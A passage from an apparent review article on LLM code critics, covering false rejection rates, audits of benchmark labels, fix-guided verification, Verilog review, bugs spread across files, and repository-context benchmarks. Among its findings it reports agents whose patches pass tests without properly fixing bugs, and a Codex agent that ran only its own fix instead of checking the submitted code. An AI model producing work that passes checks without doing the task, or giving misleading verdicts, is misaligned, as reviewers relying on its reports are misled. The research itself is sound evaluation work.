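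The checking code never called the released MBPP tests, so all 533 programs labeled correct passed, as did 252 of the buggy ones. When Farrag called the tests, 507 of the supposedly correct programs passed and none of the buggy ones did. The 533 pairs covered only 91 exercises, each with a single correct solution that appeared about six times on average. Eight of those solutions failed stronger tests, and because of the repetition they counted as correct programs 46 times. A critic that found the defect in one of them could be counted as making a false rejection each time that solution appeared.

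More than half of the 528 distinct MBPP programs labelled buggy did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told critics to ignore. When Farrag restored the indentation, 28 of them turned out to be copies of a solution that appeared to be correct. A critic that followed the prompt and accepted one of these would have been marked as wrongly accepting a buggy program.

After removing the programs whose labels the tests contradicted or could not check, Farrag had 424 correct programs and 612 buggy ones. These audited labels still depended on the tests, which could share a mistake with the program. One program that passed the audit as correct was written for an MBPP exercise that asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The exercise's own example is also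 wrong, giving 4 for an input of 5 although 4! is 24.

Farrag then examined all 135 audited "correct" programs that at least one critic had rejected under the longest prompt. Earlier checks had shown 38 of them to be defective, and counterexamples exposed 39 more, so more than half of the programs were actually wrong. For 29 of the 39 newly exposed programs, a critic that rejected the program had named the actual defect. Of the remaining programs, 29 were ambiguous, 6 kept an earlier classification, and only 23 had no defect that Farrag could find.

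Some of the programs counted as wrong failed only at a numeric limit, for example when a Java integer grew too large for its type. A teacher marking the exercise might well accept these, so it is debatable whether a critic should reject them. If programs with only this kind of defect are counted as correct, the false rejection rate rises from 3.7% to 5.0% when the critic gives only a verdict, and from 5.9% to 8.7% when it also gives an explanation and a fix.

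The adjudicated rates may also be slightly too low. Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that critics had rejected, so defective programs that every critic accepted are more likely to remain in the correct set, which lowers the rates. Ambiguous requirements could raise the rates, because programs with such requirements still count as correct even though rejecting one may be reasonable.

These hidden defects make the stronger models' results harder to interpret. Under the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the audited programs labelled correct, against 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%, against 18.4% for Qwen 3.8 Flash. The stronger models were also less affected by the longer prompt. But across all its checks, Farrag's study found 79 defective programs among the 424, so a flawless critic would have had a "false rejection" rate of 18.6% on these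 labels. Opus rejected only about 16 programs in total, so it accepted at least 63 of the 79. Even excluding the 29 that fail only at a numeric limit, it accepted at least 34 defective programs. Its lower rate is good evidence that it raises fewer objections, but only weak evidence that it judges programs more accurately.

### How many rejections concern correct code

A formula generalises the earlier example of 100 programs. Let *p* be the share of submissions that are buggy, *r* the false rejection rate and *a* the false acceptance rate. The share of rejections that concern correct code is then

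```text
(1 − p) × r / [(1 − p) × r + p × (1 − a)]
```

On the adjudicated labels, Farrag's critics wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs and wrongly accepted 0.8% of buggy ones when they explained and fixed. At those rates, if 10 of 100 submissions are buggy, the critics would reject about 5.3 of the 90 correct programs and 9.9 of the 10 buggy ones, so 35% of their rejections would be wrong. If 30 of the 100 are buggy, they would reject about 4.1 of the 70 correct programs and 29.8 of the 30 buggy ones, and 12% of their rejections would be wrong.

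The table repeats the calculation with the other error rates.

| Error rates used | Wrong rejections, 10 in 100 buggy | Wrong rejections, 30 in 100 buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models, adjudicated labels, verdict only | 25% | 8% |
| Newer models, adjudicated labels, explanation and fix | 35% | 12% |
| Newer models, audited labels, explanation and fix | 59% | 27% |
| Original models, original scoring, explanation and fix | 86% | 61% |

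The share of rejections that are wrong depends as much on which labels are used as on how much of the code is buggy. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, most rejections would be wrong at the rates measured with the audited labels, but most would be right at the rates measured with the adjudicated labels. If only 2 in 100 are buggy, about three quarters of rejections would be wrong even at the adjudicated rates.

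When 10 of every 100 submitted programs are buggy, asking for an explanation and a fix along with the verdict adds about two false rejections per 100 submissions. It barely changes the number of bugs caught, which is 9.9 out of 10 with either prompt. The longer prompt is therefore worse if a team uses only the verdict. Teams that read the explanations and try the fixes get some benefit, depending on how good the fixes are.

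### What the fixes do

Farrag ran the fixes that critics proposed for buggy programs they had correctly rejected, and 93.1% of the 3,643 fixes passed the exercises' tests. Many exercises have only a few tests, so some of these fixes may be incomplete. The pass rate was 85.1% on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have 80 and 35 times as many tests as the original collections, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

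The explanations also seemed reliable. An LLM judge found that 99.5% of them pointed to the planted change. Jin and Chen had reported lower agreement, between 38% and 75%, but they checked whether an explanation matched the bug's category, such as "operator misuse" or "missing logic". A critic can point to the right line and still describe the mistake in terms that fit another category. The two studies also used different models.

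Fixes to correct programs were riskier. Critics proposed 406 fixes for programs that the audit had labelled correct, and 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or did not run. That rate understates the risk, because some of these programs had real defects that the fixes repaired. After Farrag excluded the programs known to be defective, 35 of the remaining 121 fixes (28.9%) failed or did not run. The sample is small (the 95% interval runs from 14% to 44%), but a developer who applied such fixes without testing them would probably break a working program fairly often.

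Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same danger in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, where the reviewer's version always replaced the original. One model wrote a solution to a competitive programming problem, and another returned either the same program or a corrected one, without running it. Claude Opus 4.7's own drafts solved 91.4% of the 116 problems. GPT-5.5's review lowered that to 82.8%, because it repaired 3 drafts and broke 13. With the roles reversed, Opus raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. The reviewers differed in skill, but GPT-5.5 also had fewer bugs to repair and more working programs to break, because more of the drafts it reviewed were already correct.

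### Checking a rejection by running the code

Jin and Chen proposed a way to use the critic's own fix against a false rejection, which they called a fix-guided verification filter. Whenever the critic rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the exercise's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. What happens next depends on the results:

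- If both versions pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to an acceptance.
- If the submitted program passes and the fix fails, the critic has broken a working program, and the filter again changes the verdict to an acceptance.
- If the submitted program fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the exercise's own tests and has the critic judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

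A critic might reject the correct version of the shop's `last_orders` function, which includes `reverse=True`, over the imaginary crash described earlier, and replace `ranked[:n]` with `ranked[:min(n, len(ranked))]`. The two versions return the same orders for every input. The filter compares only their outputs, so it would accept the original function without evaluating the critic's argument.

In the original study, the filter reduced average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose slightly in several cases, because a buggy program can also give the same outputs as its fix on every input the filter tests.

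When Farrag ran the filter on the newer critics' answers, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections and lowered the false rejection rate on Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%. False acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The benefit was smaller partly because the filter correctly kept many of the rejections that had been counted as false. It kept 82 because the program and the fix gave different outputs on a generated input. Farrag found that the requirement allowed the input in 64 of these cases and supported the fix's output in 57 of those 64. Of the 58 rejections of programs that Farrag had not shown to be defective, the filter reversed 30.

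The filter in the original experiment used the benchmark's own tests, which a reviewer of new code would not have. Farrag therefore replaced them with the examples printed in the requirement, and the false rejection rate after filtering was again 8.6%. Comparing the two versions with each other is evidently enough for most of the filtering, at least for functions this small.

Giving critics the results of running those examples before they judged was much less effective. It reduced false rejection by 1.5 points on the audited labels and by 0.4 points on the adjudicated ones, and the interval for the smaller reduction included zero. The examples usually cover ordinary inputs, while many of the disputes were about unusual ones, such as very large integers, negative arguments or text with accented letters. A correct result on `[3, 1, 2]`, for example, is little evidence of how a function handles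 repeated values.

A critic that can run code could in principle check whether the bugs it reports are real. Farrag gave 300 of the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's Codex agent, which used GPT-6.2 Astra and had permission to run Python. It caught all 157 buggy programs but also rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones, or 18.2%, against an average of 8.8% for the six critics without tools. Execution may not have helped more because the agent ran the program as submitted only once. According to the session logs, it ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only that, which can't show that the original was broken.

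The test covered only one agent at one setting, and some of the 26 programs may have had defects that the audit missed. The agent also used a different model from the six critics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to run code. The result does show that a critic with an interpreter may not use it to check whether a bug it reports exists.

### Hardware designs

In a study published the same month, Mahmud tested twelve models on Verilog rather than Python or Java. Each model judged 114 correct and 114 buggy circuit modules. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-writing models, and Mahmud confirmed the labels by simulating the circuits.

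The critics again erred mostly by rejecting good code. They rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. Eleven of the twelve critics accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, while the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 59% for GPT-4.1. The strongest critics made few errors of either kind, so a critic can catch bugs without rejecting much correct code.

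Many rejections came from misapplied rules of Verilog. One module shifts a four-bit number to the left and stores the result in an eight-bit variable. In such an assignment, Verilog widens the number to eight bits before shifting it, so 1011 shifted three places becomes 01011000 and no bits are lost. Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed, with a stated confidence of 98%, that the shift would cut the number to four bits and leave 1000. Other critics invented requirements about timing or resets, or objected to legal features of SystemVerilog, the newer form of Verilog.

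Some labels were wrong here too. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and removed six because the "buggy" module was equivalent to the correct one and failed only through quirks of the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of the apparent false acceptances. In the remaining pairs, there was only one correct design that all twelve critics rejected, and its specification disagreed with the reference solution.

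The Verilog study also helps explain Jin and Chen's result about explanations. By default, the critics gave the verdict first and then the reason. Telling three weaker models to trace the circuit step by step, but still give the verdict first, lowered their accuracy by about one point on average. Requiring the trace before the verdict raised their accuracy by 13 points. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%. An explanation seems to help when the model writes it early enough to affect the verdict.

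As false rejections fell, two of the three models accepted more buggy code, which Mahmud's abstract does not mention. GPT-4.1's false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.6% to 14.0%. Only the third model, Gemma 4 31B, made far fewer false rejections without accepting more bugs. Asking a model five times and taking the majority verdict did not help, because it gave the same answer all five times in at least 93% of cases.

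### Subtler bugs and longer code

Critics in both paired studies caught nearly all the buggy programs, but *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested a critic on harder bugs in short code, and it missed most of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to HumanEval+ and MBPP+ exercises, and Dong kept the ones that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. A critic based on GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of these as seriously defective in one reading. After eight readings, it had flagged 30.0% of them, along with 16.0% of the correct solutions.

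Part of that low recall is again due to the answer key. Two LLM raters judged that in 44 of 57 missed cases, the exercise's description did not specify what the hidden tests expected. Still, the contrast with the paired studies shows that even for short functions, a false acceptance rate of 1% depends on which bugs the code contains.

The most useful result for longer code is that critics still hallucinate bugs when they can see the whole program. Missing context can't be the only cause, so giving critics more files won't remove all the hallucinated bugs. The rates measured on short functions don't apply to large projects, where a reviewer comments on a change, seldom has a precise written requirement for each function, and may also have to judge speed or security.

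More code also gives a critic more chances to be wrong. If a critic had a 5.9% chance of rejecting each correct function, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 70% of changes that touched twenty correct functions. This is only an illustration, because errors within one project are probably related. In Mahmud's data, the longer designs, with several interacting blocks, also attracted the most false rejections, though the longest module had only 134 lines. Length may not explain this, because the shorter designs came from an older collection that the models may have seen in training.

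The fix-guided filter also becomes harder to use, because it needs a function that can run on its own and inputs with known right answers, and a project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that a change adds. *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to pull requests by training a model to score each complaint without running tests. The score should fall when an edit repairs the alleged defect and stay the same when an edit changes something unrelated. Given defective code and its repaired version, the system told them apart 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

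## Bugs spread over several lines, places or files

Short functions show that a critic can invent bugs even when it sees the whole program. In larger programs it can also read every relevant line and still miss a bug, because no single line is wrong. Suppose the shop's programmers decide that `last_orders` should list the newest orders from oldest to newest, and they update its description to match. The code that issues refunds is in another file, and nobody changes it:

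```python
# orders.py
def last_orders(orders, n):
    """Return the n most recent orders, oldest first."""
    return sorted(orders, key=order_date)[-n:]

# refunds.py
def refund_latest(customer):
    latest = last_orders(customer.orders, 5)[0]
    refund(latest)
```

The refund code was correct when the list began with the newest order. Now it refunds the fifth most recent order, or the oldest one if the customer has fewer than five.

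`last_orders` matches its description, and taking the first item of a list is normal. The bug is the mismatch between the two. To report it, a critic has to open `refunds.py`, work out what order the refund code needs the list in, compare that with the order `last_orders` now returns, and explain the conflict in a comment. It misses the bug if it fails at any of these steps. The missing `reverse=True` in the earlier diff was much easier to catch because it contradicted a description one line above it.

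Changing `[0]` to `[-1]` in the refund code is enough to fix this bug. Researchers usually classify bugs by how many lines, functions or files the repair changed, because project histories record that, while nobody records how much code a reader had to compare. The size of a repair is only a rough guide to how far apart the evidence of the bug was. The refund bug would count as a one-line bug, while a misspelled name corrected in twenty files would count as widely scattered, even though anyone could understand it.

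### Finding every place

A simple model shows how spreading a bug over more places might make it harder to find in full. Suppose a critic finds each of a bug's *k* places with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then finds all of them with probability *p*^*k*. If *p* is 0.9, that probability is 0.90 for one place, 0.73 for three and 0.53 for six. A critic that looks reliable on one-line bugs would therefore miss part of almost half the bugs that involve six places.

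The assumption of independence is doubtful. A critic that reads the refund code can look up `last_orders` by name, so finding one place makes it easier to find the other. In that case, the model underestimates the chance of finding the bug. It overestimates that chance if each place in a scattered bug is harder to find than the line of a local one. It also ignores the possibility that a critic reads both places and still doesn't see that they conflict.

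Developers may not need the critic to find every place. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which rises with *k*. If *p* is 0.3 and there are six places, a critic finds all six in fewer than one bug in 1,000, but at least one in 88% of bugs. For a developer who knows the shop's code, a pointer to the refund page might be enough. But a partial comment can also do harm, because the developer may see nothing wrong with the line and dismiss the comment as a hallucinated bug, or may repair that one place and leave the others broken.

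### Locating, repairing and noticing

Most research on scattered bugs studies fault localisation or program repair rather than code review. In fault localisation, the code is already known to be broken, and the model has to find where. In program repair, the model has to write a working fix, and researchers often mark the faulty lines and supply failing tests. A critic usually has neither marked lines nor failing tests, so it has to work out whether there is a bug at all, and it should report nothing if the code is fine.

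A model can be good at repairing bugs and bad at noticing them, or the reverse. If it has failing tests to check its attempts against, it might use trial and error to repair a bug it would never have noticed. It might also notice that two files are inconsistent about the order of a list but be unable to write a patch that compiles. Results on locating and repairing bugs are useful evidence about critics only where the difficulty comes from something critics also have to do.

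### Locating a bug that someone has reported

In *Large Language Models for Fault Localization*, Xiao, Gong and colleagues (2025) gave models one Java file at a time and asked for the exact lines that contained bugs. They tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both April 2025), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (November 2024). Some of the files came from HumanEval-Java, a set of 163 short programs with planted bugs. The others contained 395 real bugs from Defects4J, a widely used collection of bugs in open-source Java projects.

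An answer was an exact match only if it listed all the buggy lines and no others. The researchers asked each model each question 13 times and estimated Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten answers is an exact match. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on both HumanEval-Java (68.7%) and Defects4J (only 5.8%). Its Defects4J score rose to 23.9% when the prompt also included the bug report, a description of the problem from the project's records.

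The number of buggy lines in a file made a large difference. These are the Pass@10 scores on Defects4J:

| Buggy lines in the file | Files | Gemini, no bug report | Gemini, with bug report | Other three models, with bug report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 10.1% | 46.1% | 19.5–28.2% |
| 2 | 83 | 4.8% | 11.2% | 8.4–12.1% |
| 3 | 42 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 0–4.8% |
| 4 or more | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0–1.5% |

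Every model scored in single digits on bugs spanning three or more lines, even with a bug report and ten attempts. The bug report helped a great deal with one-line bugs but hardly at all with the largest group.

The first row of the table shows that even one-line bugs can be difficult. Gemini scored 77.0% on them in HumanEval-Java but 10.1% in Defects4J without a report. The Defects4J files are much longer. Xiao and colleagues' token counts for GPT-4.1 mini average about 340 per prompt for HumanEval-Java and 8,300 for Defects4J. The HumanEval-Java programs are about as short as the answers OpenAI used to train CriticGPT, so high scores on code of that length are weak evidence of performance on whole files from real projects.

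The *p*^*k* model correctly predicts that scores tend to fall as the number of buggy lines rises, but it predicts the scores themselves poorly. Gemini's results on HumanEval-Java fit it closely, though probably by coincidence. Gemini scored 77.0%, 59.3% and 46.2% on programs with one, two and three buggy lines, and the square and cube of 77.0% are 59.3% and 45.7%. But only 13 programs had three buggy lines, and all four LLMs did better on the eight programs with four or more. On Defects4J with bug reports, Gemini's score fell faster than the model predicts (11.2% for two lines, against a predicted 21.3%), and DeepSeek-V3's fell more slowly (12.1% against 3.8%). Pass@10 also combines ten attempts, whereas *p*^*k* describes a single one.

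Exact matching is a harsh standard for a tool that gives people hints. When Gemini was given bug reports, on average 41% of the lines it named in a Defects4J file were buggy, and it found 33% of the buggy lines. A developer could often start from an answer like that. But the study also made the task easier by giving the models each file affected by a bug separately, so they did not have to find the others.

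Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, did test agents on bugs that cross files. They used 229 recent bugs in LLVM, a large open-source project for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions. Each agent could search and edit the code, build it and run tests. It also received a small input that triggered the bug and the name of the faulty component. To measure localisation, the researchers took the last patch that the agent had tested and calculated what share of the files and functions in the developers' own fix it had changed. GPT-5, working in an agent that the researchers had designed for LLVM, had the highest recall overall:

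| What the developers' fix changed | Bugs | Files recalled | Functions recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 172 | 81.4% | 48.8% |
| Several functions in one file | 34 | 82.4% | 26.2% |
| Several files | 23 | 28.9% | 17.9% |

With a general-purpose agent, the average function recall of five models fell similarly, from 35.6% for bugs in one function to 11.8% for bugs spread over several files.

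In the *p*^*k* model, the chance of finding *everything* falls as the number of places grows, but the average share found stays at *p*. Here the average share also fell, possibly because agents often changed one place and stopped. The fixes that crossed files changed an average of 5.1 functions in 2.8 files, so an agent that edited one correct function would typically score around 20% for functions and 36% for files, close to GPT-5's scores. These figures are imprecise because there were only 23 such bugs.

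An agent can also get a low recall by fixing the bug differently from the developers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) found strong signs of this when they ran four coding agents on 404 Java and Python bugs whose fixes had more than one hunk. Claude Code's patches passed all the tests for 92.8% of the bugs, but even Codex, the best agent at localisation, edited every file in the developers' fix for only 75.3%. Claude Code must therefore have passed the tests on at least about 70 bugs without editing every file the developers had changed.

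Some of those patches were probably good alternatives, and others may have passed the tests without properly fixing the bug. That second problem was common in the LLVM study. GPT-5's patches passed the tests for 51.5% of the bugs, but an experienced LLVM developer reviewed them and judged only 20.1% of the bugs resolved. Across all ten combinations of model and agent, the reviewer accepted only one patch for a bug that crossed files. The reviewer identified bad localisation as one of the main faults, especially for bugs that affected several files or functions.

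A model can also find the right file without understanding the code. If a user reports that logging in fails, it can guess `auth/login.py` from the name alone. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to rank files by how likely they were to need changing. One version saw each file's name and up to 50 of its opening lines, and it put a correct file first in 57.0% of cases. The other saw only the name and did so in 55.7%. When the researchers replaced the names with meaningless codes, the first version's score dropped to 39.7% and the second's to 0.3%.

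Qwen2.5 is an old model, and a ranking model that sees 50 lines is much more limited than an agent. When Chen and colleagues let newer systems open whole files, GPT-4.1 mini still did much worse without meaningful names, but the much more recent GPT-6.1 Sol performed about the same. The best current models probably rely less on this shortcut. It still matters for critics, because success at finding reported bugs may partly come from matching words in the bug report to file names, and a critic reviewing new code has no bug report.

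### Repairing a bug when the places are known

If scattered bugs were hard only because models could not find every place to fix, marking those places should remove most of the difficulty. In *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025) gave models the exact location of each bug, a description of it, and the failing tests with their error messages. Their dataset, Hunk4J, is drawn from a larger version of Defects4J with 835 bugs, and contains the 372 (44.6%) whose fixes have two or more hunks. Fixes for 128 of the 835 bugs (about 15%) involve more than one file.

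The researchers measured separately how different the hunks of a fix were and how far apart. They called the first measure hunk divergence. For each pair of hunks, they calculated a lexical distance, which is 0 if the two edits have the same wording and 1 if they share none of it. They combined this with a distance between the two places. Within one file, this is the distance in the syntax tree, which represents the program's nested structure. For hunks in different files, it depends on how much of their folder paths the files share, and the formula becomes

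```text
pair divergence  = lexical distance × (1 + 2 × file distance) / 3
patch divergence = ln(number of hunks) × average pair divergence
```

For example, the median lexical distance in Hunk4J is 0.94, and the median file distance for fixes that span several files is 0.25. Two hunks with these values have a pair divergence of 0.94 × 1.5 / 3 = 0.47. The divergence of the whole fix is 0.33 if it has just those two hunks, 0.76 if it has five hunks and every pair diverges by 0.47, and 0 if it has five identical edits.

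The best of the six models, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, repaired 100 of the 372 bugs (26.9%). The fixes for the bugs it repaired had an average divergence of 0.28, compared with 0.53 for the bugs it failed to repair. The other models showed the same pattern. But divergence includes the number of hunks, the distance between files and how different the edits are, so this result does not show which of these made the bugs hard.

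The researchers sorted the fixes into five classes by distance. The table shows how many bugs o4-mini repaired with the basic prompt and with an extended prompt that added similar past fixes and, after a failed attempt, the error messages.

| Class | Where the hunks are | Bugs | Basic prompt | With examples and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus | In one function | 59 | 49.2% | 64.4% |
| Cluster | In one file, not all in one function | 185 | 23.8% | 33.5% |
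| Orbit | In several files of one package | 67 | 23.9% | 28.4% |
| Sprawl | In related packages | 50 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Fragment | In distant packages | 11 | 0% | 27.3% |

Nashid and colleagues conclude that success declines as the hunks get further apart. For o4-mini with the basic prompt, nearly all of the decline over the first four classes came between the first and the second. Once the hunks were no longer in one function, it made almost no difference whether they were in one file or in related packages. None of the models repaired any of the 11 bugs in the Fragment class with the basic prompt, which the researchers call a hard boundary. But a model with a true success rate of 22% would fail on all 11 about 6% of the time by chance, and o4-mini repaired three of them when given examples and feedback.

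With the basic prompt, 215 of o4-mini's 272 failed patches did not compile, a problem that had little to do with understanding how the places were related. When the researchers gave the model the entire file, that number fell to 81, but it repaired only five more bugs. Most of the patches that now compiled failed the tests instead. The extra context evidently helped the model write valid Java much more than it helped the model coordinate the edits.

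Later systems have done much better on this kind of bug. The agents in *Beyond Accuracy* had to find the buggy code themselves, and their repair rates ranged from 27.0% for Qwen Code to 92.8% for Claude Code. Better models account for only part of the gain, because the agents could also build the program and run its tests, which o4-mini could not do with the basic prompt. The agents still succeeded less often as the hunks differed more from each other and were more spread out.

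Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, published in August, tested newer models on smaller programs. They collected 640 bugs from AtCoder, a site for programming contests, by pairing a contestant's failed C++ program with the same person's later, correct one. They kept only pairs in which the correction changed at most five lines. In the first experiment, they marked the faulty lines and gave three cheap models, each combined with two repair methods, up to ten attempts. At least one of the six combinations repaired

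- 78.5% of the 251 bugs with a single changed line
- 50.0% of the 226 bugs with one hunk of several lines
- 58.2% of the 67 bugs with several hunks of one line each
- 50.0% of the 96 bugs with several hunks, at least one of them longer than a line.

The differences among the last three groups were not statistically significant. Bugs that needed changes to more than one line were clearly harder to repair, but there is no sign here that they were harder still when those lines were apart. The programs are short, however, so even separate hunks are close together compared with hunks in two files of a large project.

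Liu and colleagues then gave the strongest cheap model, DeepSeek-V3.2, less precise bug locations. With ChatRepair, a repair method that feeds failed attempts back to the model, it repaired 292 bugs when given the lines, 237 when given only the surrounding blocks and 205 when given neither. With the other method, CodeCorrector, the number fell from 295 to 112. The results only partly support the researchers' suggestion that precise locations matter less for complex bugs, where reasoning becomes the bottleneck. Withholding the location reduced the odds of a repair by about 69% both for one-line bugs and for bugs with several one-line hunks, and by about 54% for the other two groups.

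The last experiment again marked the faulty lines, this time in 211 harder bugs that each required changes to more than one line. Within 13 attempts, GPT-5 repaired 178 of them, DeepSeek-V4-pro 171 and DeepSeek-V3.2 139. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and is well behind the best models of late 2026. Models no longer have serious difficulty repairing a small bug in several places when they know which lines are faulty and have failing tests.

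### What this means for a critic that nobody has warned

The results on locating bugs are the most relevant to critics, since a critic also has to find the affected code and connect it. Models were less likely to identify every buggy line when there were more of them, and agents found a smaller share of the functions involved when the fix spanned several files. In both cases the models were told that a bug existed, and the LLVM agents were also told which component to search. A critic without that information will probably do no better on the same code.

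The percentages from the Defects4J study don't carry over to code critics. The models in that study had to search whole files, whereas a critic usually reviews a change, and the diff directs it to a few dozen lines where new bugs are likely to be. A critic also doesn't have to list every line that a repair would edit. One comment explaining that the refund code depends on the newest order coming first would count as a full success, although an exact-match score might give it no credit.

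The repair results are less informative about critics. A patch that doesn't compile counts as a failed repair, even though the model may have diagnosed the bug correctly. Conversely, Claude Code's 92.8% doesn't show that it would have detected nine in ten of those bugs during a review, because a failing test is already proof that something is wrong. But success remained lower for widely separated hunks even when the models had every location. Part of the difficulty must therefore come after the search, in working out how the places depend on one another, and a critic has to do that too.

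Research on program repair also gives some reason to doubt that a critic should simply read more code. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python algebra library, that a model fixed correctly when given a small set of relevant files. When the researchers added more related files, the model changed an unrelated file instead.

None of these experiments measures false alarms, because every program in them had a bug. Xiao and colleagues even asked for "the exact line numbers and statements that contain bugs", which presupposes that there are some. False alarms could be a serious problem when a critic looks for mismatches between places in the code. A change that touches 20 functions contains 190 pairs of functions that might conflict. Most of these pairs are unrelated, but if a critic compared 50 of them and wrongly reported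 a conflict in 2%, it would add an average of one hallucinated bug to every such review. To avoid this, it would have to check what each function expects, which may mean opening files that the change does not touch. Review agents can do that, but they sometimes comment without opening the file that contains the fault.

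## Does more context help? AACR-Bench and SWE-PRBench

A critic that sees only the shop's changed `last_orders` function cannot know that the refund code relies on the old order of the list. Two benchmarks from early 2026, AACR-Bench and SWE-PRBench, used real pull requests to test whether showing a critic more of the repository helps. Both reported that extra code often made reviews worse, but their evidence for this is weak. Most of the apparent harm in AACR-Bench comes from mislabelled rows in a table, and the code added in SWE-PRBench came from an outdated version of the files. The more believable result is that a few automatically chosen snippets make little difference to what a critic finds.

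### Issues that need the line, the file or the repository

AACR-Bench contains 200 pull requests from 50 open-source projects in ten programming languages. The engineers who checked its 1,505 issues also recorded how much context a reviewer needs to raise each one. The changed hunk is enough for 754 issues. Another 518 require the rest of the file, and 233 require other files or the pull request's title and description.

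Zhang and colleagues ran five models on these pull requests in four ways. In the simplest, the model gets one hunk of the change at a time, with the title and description but not the rest of the diff. Two other methods add three snippets from the repository. One picks them with BM25, a standard search formula that matches shared words and gives rare words more weight. The other uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar pieces of code get similar numbers. In the fourth method, the model works inside the coding agent Claude Code and chooses which files to open.

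A comment counts as a match if it overlaps the lines of a reference issue and an LLM judge decides that it makes the same point. Without any added code, the models had the following recall:

| Model, no added code | Hunk is enough (754) | File needed (518) | Repository needed (233) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45.8% | 40.5% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 32.4% | 36.9% |
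| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 33.8% | 22.6% | 17.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31.4% | 24.9% | 21.0% |

Every model did worse on repository issues than on hunk issues, by margins ranging from about 2 points for DeepSeek to 16 for Qwen. The figures in the last column are still surprisingly high. Given only a single hunk, GPT-5.2 found 100 of the 233 issues that supposedly need the wider repository.

Some of these issues depend only on the pull request's title or description, which the model had. A critic can also raise a concern that it cannot confirm. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Claude noticed an oddly formatted name in a Russian translation file and advised the author to check it against the files for other languages. Such a comment could match a reference issue about mismatched names, even though the critic never looked at the other files and the author still has to check them.

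The way Zhang and colleagues built the list probably raised recall too. All five models were among the six that had supplied comments for it, so a model could score by repeating its own earlier comments. When the list was built, the six models together found only 31 (about 8%) of the 391 issues that came from human reviewers. A recall near 50% on the full list is therefore better evidence about the issues that models tend to raise than about the ones that people raise.

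### Thirty-seven comments per pull request

Without added code, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a recall of 42.86% and a precision of 8.70%. That works out to 645 matched issues in some 7,400 comments, or about 37 comments per pull request, about three of which match a listed issue. As an agent, Claude had a recall of 10.10% and a precision of 39.90%, which works out to about 150 matched issues in some 380 comments, or about two comments per pull request.

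The procedure explains some of the volume of comments. The reported averages imply that the 200 pull requests contain about 4,300 hunks, and the program requests a separate review of each one. The prompt instructs the model to comment on maintainability and readability as well as bugs. Its sample comment is about a missing docstring (the description at the top of a function), so a model that follows the sample will produce many nitpicks.

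A precision near 10% on the finished benchmark is still hard to reconcile with the engineers' own judgments, since they accepted more than half of the model comments they reviewed when they built the list. They reviewed 2,145 candidates and accepted 1,114 issues that came only from models. That is about 52% if all the candidates came from models, as the paper describes them. The dataset's documentation leaves unclear whether the total includes the 391 human issues. If it does, the engineers accepted about 64% of the rest.

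Selection accounts for part of this. Six models in two review systems produced the candidates, so each combination supplied about 180 on average, or less than one per pull request. The critic in the test wrote 37. If it lists the problems it is most confident about first, the other 36 will usually be worse.

The other part is that a comment counts as "wrong" here if it doesn't match an issue on the list. The six models had raised 1,145 of the listed issues, and 1,027 of those (90%) were each raised by only one model. With so little overlap, another round of reviews will probably find more valid issues that aren't on the list. In the benchmark's documentation, Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call the share of unmatched comments a "noise rate" and describe it as the proportion of invalid or incorrect comments.

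Nobody has checked how many of Claude's roughly 6,800 unmatched comments are valid. If one in ten were, its precision would be about 18% rather than 8.7%. If half were, it would be about 54%, though that seems unlikely for a critic that averages almost two comments per hunk. Recall and precision use the same number of matches, so a critic apparently gets credit for an issue only once, and a second comment making the same point counts as an error and lowers its precision.

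One of the paper's own examples of a bad comment illustrates the problem. A change to the search project RAGFlow contained this condition, in which `ty` is the type of a database column:

```python
if ty.lower().find("cha"):
```

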